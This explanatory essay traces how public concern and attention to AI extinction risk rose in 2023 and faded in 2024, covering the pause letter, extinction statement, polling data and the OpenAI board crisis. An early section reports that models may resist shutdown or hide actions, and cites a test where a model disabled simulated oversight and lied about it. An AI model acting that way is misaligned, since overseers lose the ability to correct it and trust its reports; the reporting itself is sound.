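# How the 2023 surge of attention to AI risk faded during 2024

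## The warnings of 2023 and the events of 2024

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. It is one kind of catastrophic risk, which covers any very large harm from AI, such as an attack that kills many people but does not end humanity. For years, existential risk mostly interested a small circle of researchers and philosophers. It became international news between March and May 2023, when thousands of people signed a call to pause the training of the largest AI systems and the heads of three leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement about extinction. Much of that attention had faded by the end of 2024. Commentators have offered many explanations, including a boardroom fight at one company and the US presidential campaign.

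### Why an AI system might escape human control

The argument starts from how companies build these systems. Programmers train a large model instead of writing rules for its behaviour. During training, a computer adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model's outputs score well on some measure. Nobody can yet tell from those numbers everything the model has learned to do. The measure is also only a stand-in for what the developers want, so a model can score well without doing what they want.

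The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the research, contains examples of how this happens. In one experiment, feedback on a model's answers made the model better at convincing human evaluators that it was right, but did not make it more accurate. In another, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Getting the coin and going to that spot had produced the same results in training, so the researchers could not tell from the agent's perfect training record which of the two it had learned.

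An agent that runs to the wrong corner of a game is harmless, but a wrong goal could be dangerous in a system that can make long plans, act through the internet and predict what its overseers will do. Almost any goal is easier to reach if the system keeps running and nobody corrects it. A capable system with a slightly wrong goal could therefore resist shutdown or conceal what it was doing as a means to that goal. It could do so without hating humans or being conscious.

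For an AI system to cause a disaster by undermining human control, it must be able to do so, tend to do so, and have been given enough access to do damage. Some sceptics think AI will never have the necessary abilities, while others think monitoring will catch the bad behaviour in time. Expert opinion in the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) ranged from "implausible" to "likely", with a group in between who thought the odds were modest but the stakes high enough to matter. People could also lose control gradually, by handing over one decision after another until they cannot take them back.

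In 2023 the case rested largely on reasoning of this kind, and people making it then and for most of 2024 had much less evidence to cite than was available later. Even in January 2025 the reviewers recorded only modest advances towards the relevant abilities. One of the clearer laboratory results came out only in December 2024. Researchers told a model to reach its goal "at all costs", and it disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then produced false statements about having done so. By August 2026 *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) had added control-undermining behaviour and highly autonomous cyber agents to its account of the evidence, but it still treated these as components of the danger and did not claim that current systems can cause a full loss of control.

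### From GPT-4 to the extinction statement

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released its model GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and Guzman's *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4* (2023) reported the release the same day. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4*, the new model passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers, while the previous model had scored around the bottom 10%. GPT-4 still made up facts and made simple reasoning errors.

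The first organised response was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which became known as the pause letter. The institute, whose founders included the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, had long pressed for more regulation of AI (Fortune, 2023). The signatories called on all AI labs to stop, for at least six months, training any system more powerful than GPT-4. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit.

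A longer list of proposals for policymakers followed: new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on AI output, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. The request for a pause was narrower than much of the argument about it suggested. The institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it was not seeking a ban on all AI research, or on systems already on the market.

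The institute dates the letter 22 March, but the news broke on 29 March, by which time more than 1,100 people had signed. Headlines focused on Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, but Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists alive, carried more weight within the field. Mila, the Quebec institute he founded, announced his signature in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. The historian Yuval Noah Harari also signed. The letter's page now shows 31,810 signatures.

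Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute refused to sign the letter. He had spent some twenty years trying to get the industry to take the danger seriously, and in TIME on 29 March he argued that the letter understated the problem and asked for too little, though he thought a six-month pause would be better than none. He expected that building a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present conditions would kill everyone on Earth. Engineers normally learn from failed attempts, he argued, but nobody would survive this kind of failure to learn from it. He thought a solution might easily take thirty years.

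Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exemption for governments or militaries, and a cap on training computation that would fall over time. He wrote that states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and accept some risk of nuclear exchange. Critics read this as a call for violence, or even for nuclear strikes. Within two days he added notes explaining that he meant lawful, conventional attacks to enforce an international agreement against a country that might retaliate. He did not expect any government to take up the proposal.

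Geoffrey Hinton was harder to dismiss as a fringe figure. His research on neural networks underlies today's AI systems, and on 1 May he announced that he had left Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. He added that Google had behaved responsibly. According to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023), he had once thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 or more years away, but no longer did. He wanted scientists to hold off expanding AI until they knew whether they could control it.

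But much of what he told reporters that week concerned more immediate risks: convincing fakes, lost jobs, and "bad actors" who might manipulate elections or instigate violence. The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs Godfather of AI cautions misuse of AI* put the warning about bad actors ahead of the others.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published the one-sentence extinction statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and executives from Microsoft. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) pointed out that Meta's leaders did not sign. Other signatories listed on the center's *Statement on AI Risk* include Bill Gates, the US congressman Ted Lieu and Ilya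 Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist.

The organisers deliberately kept the statement short. In a brief preamble, they explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to make it common knowledge how many experts shared that concern. The approach worked, but its drawback was that the statement committed signatories to no pause, law or date. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei could therefore sign it while running exactly the kind of project that signatories of the earlier pause letter wanted to stop.

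### What the signatories disagreed about

The tens of thousands of signatures do not show that all the signers expected AI to destroy humanity. The pause letter asked whether we should let machines flood us with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace us, or risk losing control of civilisation. Someone could sign because of any one of these concerns without sharing the others.

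For *Why They're Worried*, two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), emailed 143 people, most of them early signatories of the open letter calling for a six-month pause, and asked why they had signed. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories. Almost nobody had signed with much hope that the pause would happen, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe.

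Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter, but he valued it as a public statement by technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market. He wanted people to deal with the "clear and present danger" first. Benjamin Rosman, who works on robotics and AI in Johannesburg, worried about fraudsters cloning voices to fake kidnappings and people using AI to make toxic agents. Phillip Isola of MIT was most worried about weapons. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought a few companies were close to becoming more powerful than the largest states, and that everyone else was walking into that blindly. Most interviewees brought up job losses.

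At the other end, James Koppel, a software researcher, held that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity was reason enough not to pursue powerful AI.

This sample is small and lopsided. The students wrote to people whose addresses they could find, added nearly every early signatory from MIT, and heard back from about a quarter. Their figure of more than 50,000 signatures is also hard to reconcile with the institute's own count. The study can't support an estimate of what share of all the signatories feared extinction, but it does support the more modest conclusion that a signature on the pause letter is weak evidence of what the signer feared. A person who signed in 2023 because they were worried about misinformation could spend 2024 talking about deepfakes, meaning realistic AI fakes of real people, without having changed their mind.

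Everyone who signed the extinction statement endorsed the view that extinction from AI deserves the same priority as nuclear war, but they did not have to agree on how likely extinction was, how soon it might come or what anyone should do about it. In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, also described misuse and misinformation as immediate risks that people were grappling with.

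### Attention and concern

Attention, which political scientists call salience, is how much the public, journalists and politicians think and talk about an issue without being asked. Concern is how worried people say they are in surveys.

People can pay less attention to a risk while remaining just as concerned about it. A woman who lives in a city on a geological fault might tell a pollster two years in a row that she is very worried about a major earthquake. But if he asked her to name the most important problem facing the city, she might say earthquakes in the week after a tremor and rents a year later.

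Attention and concern need different measurements. Counts of news stories, or open questions with no list of answers to choose from, measure attention. A direct question about AI measures concern, but it also reminds people of a subject they may not have thought about for months. Politicians mostly respond to what voters raise unprompted, so an issue can drop off the agenda while the polls on it barely change. Explaining why people stopped talking about existential risk is therefore different from explaining why they stopped believing in it, and evidence for the first explanation may not be evidence for the second.

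### Events between November 2023 and February 2025

Those who try to explain the fading point to these events, among others:

- November 2023: Britain hosts the first international AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park.
- November 2023: OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman, who returns as chief executive within days.
- January 2024: Voters in New Hampshire receive robocalls in an AI imitation of President Joe Biden's voice.
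- May 2024: Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI, leave the company.
- May 2024: South Korea and Britain host the second AI summit, in Seoul.
- June 2024: Current and former AI company employees publish the right-to-warn letter, asking for protection when they raise risks publicly.
- June 2024: The bank Goldman Sachs publishes a report questioning whether spending on generative AI will pay off.
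- July 2024: The Republican Party adopts a platform that promises to repeal Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI.
- August 2024: The European Union's AI Act enters into force.
- September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models.
- November 2024: Donald Trump wins the US presidential election.
- November 2024: News outlets report that the gains from training ever larger models are slowing.
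- January 2025: Trump revokes Biden's executive order on AI.
- February 2025: France hosts the next summit in the series, in Paris, as the AI Action Summit.

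## How far attention and concern fell

In April 2023 nearly half of Americans told pollsters they were worried that AI would end the human race. By the end of 2024 the figure was just over a third, and by spring 2026 it had climbed almost back to its starting level. Broader measures of worry about AI show conflicting trends in between. Studies of the news show roughly how little AI coverage dealt with existential risk, but they are a poor guide to when coverage of that risk shrank.

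### Concern that AI will end the human race

The best record of public concern comes from a question YouGov has asked Americans repeatedly since the pause letter made headlines. In *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), a poll of 20,810 adults on 3 April 2023, 46% were concerned that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth" (19% very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned). The later polls had much smaller samples.

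| Date of poll | People asked | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 43% |
| 14–18 March 2024 | 1,073 adult citizens | 39% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 adult citizens | 36% |
| 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 adult citizens | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 43% |
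| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | 45% |

Chance alone can move a poll result by a few points. If a pollster draws n people at random and a share p of them give some answer, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n). This is 0.35 percentage points for 46% of 20,810 people and 1.44 for 36% of 1,110 people. The standard error of the difference between two separate polls is the square root of the sum of their squared errors, or 1.48 points here. The fall from 46% to 36% is more than six times that error.

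This somewhat overstates the certainty, because YouGov picks respondents from its volunteer panel instead of drawing them at random, then weights their answers to match the population. The weights in its 2026 poll ranged from about 0.05 to 5 (YouGov, 2026), so one person's answer could count a hundred times as much as another's. Such weighting makes results noisier. YouGov puts the margin of error for December 2024 at about 4 points. A margin of error is normally 1.96 standard errors, so the standard error was about 2 points. With that correction, the fall is nearly five standard errors, still far too large to attribute to chance.

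The evidence for the smaller changes is much weaker. The drop from 39% in March 2024 to 36% in December is about one standard error after accounting for weighting, and a gap that size would appear roughly three times in ten even if nobody had changed their mind. YouGov described the level in March 2025 as little changed from December. All three results are consistent with concern staying near 37% for a year.

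Most of the fall came early. About seven of the ten points had gone by the time YouGov finished its poll on 18 March 2024, which is a problem for any explanation that relies on later events. Given the margin of error, the true figure could be anywhere from about three to eleven. It is also unclear from the polls whether concern slid steadily or dropped over the winter. YouGov's November 2023 result was three points below April's and four above the following March's, and each of those changes is about as large as chance alone could plausibly produce.

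Besides sampling error, changes to the polls make the results harder to compare. The polls of 3 April and 20 November 2023 covered all adults, while those from 2024 onwards covered only adult citizens, so the population changed in the same winter that the series fell four points. The surrounding questions also changed. People who took the first poll had just answered a question about AI overtaking human intelligence and another that quoted the pause letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity", which could easily have made them anxious.

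People raised this objection at the time, and YouGov tested it within days. Its poll of 7–11 April asked only citizens, dropped the question about intelligence and moved the pause question to after the one on extinction. It first asked how likely humanity was to end within various periods, from ten years to a million. It then listed AI alongside eight other possible causes of extinction and let people answer that AI could not possibly end humanity, which 10% did. Even with these changes, 18% were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, almost exactly as before. The fall from this poll to 36%, comparing only citizens, is still about four standard errors.

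The test is reassuring but not conclusive, because YouGov changed several things at once and the effects may have cancelled out. Asking people to contemplate the end of humanity might have raised their worry about as much as leaving out the pause letter lowered it. Support for a six-month pause did fall between the same two polls, from 69% to 61% on an identically worded question, although only about a third of the second sample saw that wording. A few points of the later ten-point decline in concern could be an artefact of this sort, but it is unlikely that all ten are.

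The share of Americans who were at least somewhat concerned that AI would wipe out humanity fell by about a fifth, but even at the low point it was more than one in three. The share who were very concerned fell from 19% in April 2023 to 15% in March 2024 and 14% a year later. Overall concern had risen again to 43% by June 2025 (YouGov, 2025), and the 45% recorded in spring 2026 is statistically indistinguishable from the original 46%.

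### What people mean when they tick "concerned"

The April 2023 test is also a reason not to treat these percentages as settled beliefs. YouGov first asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race, without naming a cause, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. It then asked about causes one by one, and the share was 66% for nuclear weapons, 66% for world war, 53% for a pandemic, 52% for climate change and 46% for AI.

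Taken literally, these answers are inconsistent, because anyone who fears that nuclear weapons will end the human race should fear the end of the human race at least as much. The pollsters recognised this as the conjunction fallacy, in which a specific story seems more likely than the general case that includes it. Naming a danger helps people picture it, which makes them worry more.

If people's answers depend partly on how vividly a danger comes to mind, someone who has read several articles about killer AI that month will probably report more concern than they would a year later, even if they haven't rethought the risk. Some of the ten-point fall in reported concern may therefore reflect a fall in attention, but the polls offer no way to tell how much.

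Concern was higher among people who used AI or felt they knew a lot about it. In April 2023, 63% of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about extinction, against 37% of those who never used them. In December 2024, YouGov found that 49% of people who felt they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, well above the national figure. Age may account for some of this, since young people use AI more and were also more concerned. In the 2023 test, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned, against 30% of those over 64.

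### Worry about AI in general

If Americans had become less worried about AI in general, other fears about it would have shrunk along with the fear of extinction. Three long-running questions bear on whether this happened.

Each year the Pew Research Center asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both, and *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Pew recruits its panel by randomly sampling home addresses, which gives nearly every adult a chance of selection. The polling firm Gallup and Bentley University ask whether AI does more harm than good. They surveyed 5,458 adults for the first round in May 2023 (Bentley-Gallup, 2023) and 5,835 a year later (Gallup, *Americans Express Real Concerns About Artificial Intelligence*,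 2024). In the polls where it asks about extinction, YouGov also asks whether AI's effects on society will be positive or negative.

| Source | Answer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy and colleagues | More concerned than excited | 52% | 51% | 50% | – |
| Gallup | More harm than good | 40% | 31% | 31% | 39% |
| YouGov | Negative for society | – | 42% (March), 34% (December) | 40% (March), 47% (June) | 46% (April) |

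Concern on the Pew question rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and stayed there. The share of people who had heard or read a lot about AI also rose, from 33% in 2023 to 40% in 2024 and 47% in 2025. Any change in the fear of extinction therefore happened while people were hearing more about AI.

The Gallup figure fell by nine points, many times the sampling error for samples this large. Most of the change came from people over 30. Other answers in the same survey barely changed. Three-quarters of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in both years, and about 77% had little or no trust in businesses to use it responsibly in 2024, similar to the year before. Concern later rose again, most of all among young adults. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 47% of those aged 18 to 29 now think AI does more harm than good, compared with 27% in 2024.

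Gallup asks whether AI does more harm or good, while Pew asks how people feel about AI in daily life, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. In 2024 more than half of Americans told Gallup that AI did equal amounts of harm and good. Someone who moved from "more harm" to "equal" would no longer be among Gallup's 40% who saw more harm, but might feel just as uneasy about AI and give Pew the same answer as before. Americans may have become less sure in 2024 that AI was doing harm overall without coming to like it any better.

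Answers to YouGov's question about society don't quite fit either pattern. In March 2024, 42% expected negative effects, which YouGov compared with 35% in June 2023, when it had asked a somewhat different question about the effects of various technologies. General pessimism may therefore have been rising while fear of extinction was falling. Between March and December 2024, pessimism fell by eight points while concern about extinction hardly changed. Both rose in 2025. The words people picked in YouGov's polls to describe their feelings about advances in AI barely changed, with 49% choosing "concerned" in March 2024, 46% that December and 47% the following March.

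### Attention

To measure attention to AI risk, the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of extinction risks, asked Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction in the next century. Before seeing any material about AI, about 6.9% mentioned it in December 2022 and 12.3% in April 2023 (Existential Risk Observatory, 2023).

That is a large proportional rise, but from a very low base. In April 2023, 46% of Americans were concerned about extinction from AI when a pollster raised it, but only about one person in eight mentioned it unprompted. The April sample was 350 people recruited online, so the 12.3% represents about 43 people. The comparison ends that month, before the extinction statement, so it covers part of the rise and none of the fall.

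A much later poll shows a wide gap between concern and attention. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument in May and June 2026. About 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two issues. Without a matching poll from 2023, these figures cannot show a decline.

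*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) is the broadest count of news coverage. It gathered 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify and classify the harms they mentioned. Of the 16,312 articles that mentioned any harm, 7.24% raised existential risks, a category that included loss of control and AI-driven war as well as extinction. Half (50.6%) raised risks classed as societal, such as lost jobs and political deception, and about a third raised legal risks, such as privacy violations and bias. Existential risks appeared in under 3% of all the AI articles in the sample.

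That number is best treated as rough. When the researchers checked GPT-4o's work on 1,060 summaries of harms, they found about 15% plainly miscategorized. They also had to leave out most of the articles they wanted, often because of paywalls, and newspapers that charge readers may well have covered the subject differently. But the error would have to be very large for existential risk to have been a leading theme. In a companion analysis of six countries, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos sorted the harms by a different scheme and found that socioeconomic and environmental risks were the most common.

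The bigger problem is that 7.24% is an average over nearly three years. It combines the months before ChatGPT, the mid-2023 peak and most of 2024, so neither a spike nor a slump would show up in it.

Two smaller studies follow coverage over time, but they capture the surge rather than the decline. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) classified opinion articles in Sweden. Their number rose sharply from January 2023, and articles about short-term risks increased the most. Articles about long-term risks, including one that accused leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette, increased more modestly. Most of the articles did not argue about risk. For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), two annotators read 400 sentences about AI and danger, half from before ChatGPT's release and half from after. The share in which AI was the source of the danger roughly doubled, from 35%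 to 64% by one annotator's count and from 31% to 67.5% by the other's. Fraud, abuse and other misuse of particular tools seemed to account for most of that change.

Existential risk did not dominate the news even before attention faded. The extinction statement made headlines in 2023, but most of the alarming coverage during that year's surge concerned fraudsters, cheating students and lost jobs.

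*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) analyses 371,312 newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024, about 1.4 million posts by verified Twitter accounts, and 57 interviews with people who work in AI. It identifies whether to slow AI down or speed it up as one of three debates through which people make sense of the technology, but it does not show how that debate changed during 2024. It draws the debate largely from interviews conducted in 2021 and 2023, and does not count articles for and against a slowdown. Its only chart of themes over time uses the Twitter posts, which stop on 20 April 2023 because the company then closed off researchers' access. A chart of the same themes in the newspaper archive would cover the first half of 2024.

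None of these studies tracks web searches either. The fall in attention therefore has weaker numerical support than the fall in concern, although it is better known. The evidence for it comes mainly from what politicians, companies and campaigners did in 2024.

### Did only one fear fade?

A sceptic could argue that there is little to explain. On this view, Americans were as uneasy about AI in 2024 as in 2023, and only one fear faded, after a few months of unusual publicity.

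Considerable evidence supports this. The Pew figures are flat, and they come from the best sample. In December 2024, when fear of extinction was at its lowest, YouGov found that 68% of Americans wanted AI to be more regulated. Three months later, it found 58% very concerned about deepfakes, 53% about the erosion of privacy and 14% about extinction. Much of the general worry was never about extinction. In 2025, Kennedy and colleagues asked people who rated AI's risks to society as high to explain why in their own words, and the most common answer was that AI weakens human skills and connections. The two kinds of worry also don't have to compete, since the University of Zurich reports that people who read apocalyptic warnings remained alert to present harms.

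The Gallup results are harder to reconcile with the sceptic's view that fear of extinction was a passing scare on top of a steady background of worry. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% to 31%, and the share who feared extinction fell from 46% to 36%. Both shares fell by a little over a fifth, and by 2026 both were back within a point of their 2023 levels. A passing scare should have faded proportionally more than general worry about AI, and it would have had no obvious reason to come back.

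The sceptic's case is stronger for the news and politics than for public opinion. Existential risk was always a small part of the coverage, and its few months of prominence could end without many people changing their minds. But some of the fall in concern seems to be part of a broader shift towards more favourable views of AI, which an explanation based only on extinction warnings would not account for.

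## The view that the OpenAI board crisis discredited those giving the warnings

Most of the fall in fear of extinction came before mid-March 2024, and few of the events blamed for the fading of attention happened early enough to have caused that fall. The crisis at OpenAI in November 2023 did. The board fired Sam Altman and agreed within five days to take him back. Many commentators concluded that people frightened of AI had finally gained control of a leading AI company, nearly wrecked it for reasons they would not explain, and lost. Anyone who accepted that account had a reason to stop listening to people who feared AI.

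### Five days in November

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it restructured so it could take investors' money, but the nonprofit's board still governed everything, and OpenAI (2023) described advancing the mission as the board's fundamental responsibility. The independent directors owned no shares. The investors, including Microsoft, the largest, had no vote on who ran the company.

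Six people sat on the board that November. Altman was chief executive, Greg Brockman was president and chairman, and Ilya Sutskever was chief scientist. The other three were outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board. They announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. In a memo to staff, they wrote that he had lost their trust but again cited no specific incident (Deccan Herald, 2023).

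The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, then replaced her within two days with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any employee who wanted to follow them. By the end of Monday, 747 of the 770 staff had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board gave way, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever also signed the letter and wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the firing. In the letter's most damaging passage, reproduced in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*, the staff accused the board of telling executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission."

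OpenAI announced late on Tuesday that Altman would return, according to PBS's *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board* (2023). Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. D'Angelo kept his, and the technology executive Bret Taylor and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers joined him. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer. The business school IMD pointed out that all three departing directors were known for worrying about AI's potential harms.

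The many signatures were a judgment on the board, but they are weak evidence of what the staff thought of AI risk, since an employee could believe that AI might kill everyone and still sign. In May 2024, on The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation*, Toner said that people inside the company had heard that either Altman would come back at once or OpenAI would collapse. She said that some were about to make a lot of money from a sale of shares, others loved their teams, and some were afraid of what Altman might do to critics who spoke up. She has an obvious interest in explaining the revolt away. But Sutskever, who led OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI, also changed sides, and he later testified that he did it because he thought the company would otherwise be destroyed.

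### How effective altruism got the blame

The directors had given a reason too vague to satisfy many people, and others soon explained the decision by the directors' ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good through evidence and reasoning. The movement has funded and staffed much of the work on AI safety. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, the largest funder close to the movement, and McCauley had sat on the board of one of its main charities.

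The Wall Street Journal presented the firing as proof of effective altruism's influence and Altman's return as proof of its limits, in a headline and summary reposted by Jayakumar (2023) in *How a Fervent Belief Split Silicon Valley*. The Daily Beast blamed AI doomerism for the firing in the title of its article, *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI’s Sam Altman Firing Fiasco*. *Disaster Altruism and the Weekend Revolution at OpenAI*, a post in the newsletter Infonomena, was harsher. It argued that the weekend had woken more of Silicon Valley to a "bizarre class of people" known as safetyists, decels, doomers or effective altruists, but acknowledged that these groups only partly overlapped and that not every director belonged to one.

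Effective altruism had little goodwill left. Sam Bankman-Fried, its most famous donor, had run the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022. A jury convicted him of fraud about two weeks before the OpenAI board acted. On the Monday of the crisis, Fortune (2023) observed that for the second November in a row, a company founded by a man named Sam was in turmoil, and that both companies had links to effective altruism. But Bankman-Fried had stolen customers' money, whereas the OpenAI directors had dismissed an executive, as the company's rules allowed. The day after the Fortune article, UnHerd (2023) suggested that effective altruism "may have outlived its usefulness for the capitalist class."

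In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was helping to pay for AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics of the arrangement feared that a small network with unusual beliefs was steering lawmakers towards speculative dangers. People who already believed this could see the OpenAI crisis a month later as the same network trying to take over a company after placing its people in government.

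Some writers rejected the story at the time. The student newspaper The Gazelle, in *Microsoft Scores Temporary Coup at OpenAI* (2023), called "accelerationism vs. altruism" a misguided narrative that had delivered OpenAI's experts to Microsoft. In Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, a journalist who had interviewed Toner weeks earlier argued that the board had failed the institution but asked whether it might have had a point.

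### What the accelerationists gained

Accelerationists believe people should develop AI faster because the harm from delay outweighs the risks. If AI will cure diseases and make poor people richer, then each year of delay means that some people die or stay poor who otherwise would not have. They regard these losses as far more certain than a catastrophe nobody has seen. Many also distrust whoever would enforce a slowdown, since that authority would have great power over a technology everyone needs.

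The online movement calls itself effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a name that mocks effective altruism. It grew on Twitter from 2022, and its best-known voice was the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posted as "Beff Jezos". A month before Altman's firing, the investor Marc Andreessen brought similar ideas to a much larger audience with "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". "Decel", short for decelerationist, is the movement's insult for people who want to slow down.

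Accelerationists had warned that safety advocates would do damage if they ever held real power, but this was hard to illustrate while safety advocates mostly wrote papers and open letters. After the crisis, accelerationists could point to a company with hundreds of frightened employees and a director who seemed ready to let it collapse. A call for outside control of AI labs might have sounded prudent in the summer of 2023, but it could now remind a technology investor of the OpenAI crisis.

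The crisis's effect on the credibility of those giving the warnings is easy to overstate. OpenAI's employees and investors forced the board to back down, and they had jobs, shares and a large partnership with Microsoft to protect. Altman's return did not put an opponent of the warnings in charge, since he had signed the extinction statement six months before. The change in the board's membership mattered more for safety advocates. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told a court in 2026 that she had worried the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

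### Why the board fired Altman

The account of the board crisis as a coup holds only if the directors acted out of fear of AI. The directors have consistently denied this, and most of the later evidence supports them.

On the Monday, while the crisis was still going on, Shear (2023) wrote that he had checked before taking the job and that the board "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety". He added that he would not have taken the job without the board's support for selling OpenAI's models. The word "specific" leaves room for a more general unease about safety, and he did not say what the real reason was.

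OpenAI's new board then hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the firing resulted from a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also judged the directors' public explanation accurate. But it found that they had acted in haste, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

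There are reasons to be careful with the review's finding. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, owed their seats to the deal that brought Altman back, and a company seeking customers would rather report a quarrel than a safety problem. OpenAI also never released the full report (OODA Loop, 2024). The finding is still persuasive because Altman's opponents agree with its main point.

In May 2024 Toner gave the examples that the board had withheld. She said Altman had not told the directors in advance about the launch of ChatGPT, which they learned of on Twitter, or that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. She also said he had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and had lied to other directors to try to get her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that seemed to compare OpenAI unfavourably with its rival Anthropic. Then in October 2023,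 by her account, two executives brought the board screenshots and complained of what they called "psychological abuse". By then the four directors had concluded that they could not believe what Altman told them.

A year later, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*, Toner disputed another claim about the crisis. Reuters had reported during the crisis that researchers had written to the board about a breakthrough called Q*, and that their letter had contributed to Sam Altman's firing. Toner called this "totally false". She said the directors knew about the research but had received no such letter, and that she had not corrected the story earlier because the work was confidential. She also said she went into AI policy because AI would probably transform society and she might help that go better, not because it was "definitely gonna kill us".

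The fullest evidence came from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which accused Altman and Brockman of betraying its charitable purpose. Sutskever testified under oath on 1 October 2025. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other, and he thought they should fire Altman. He had been considering this for at least a year, but waited until several directors had left and a majority of the board was no longer "obviously friendly" with Altman.

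This is hard to reconcile with the view that effective altruists staged a coup. Toner and McCauley held two of six seats and needed both Sutskever and D'Angelo for a majority. Sutskever was hardly Toner's ally, since he had thought that publishing her paper was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director and had at one point supported removing her. His explanation that the votes had become available also accounts for the timing without any alarming discovery in the laboratory.

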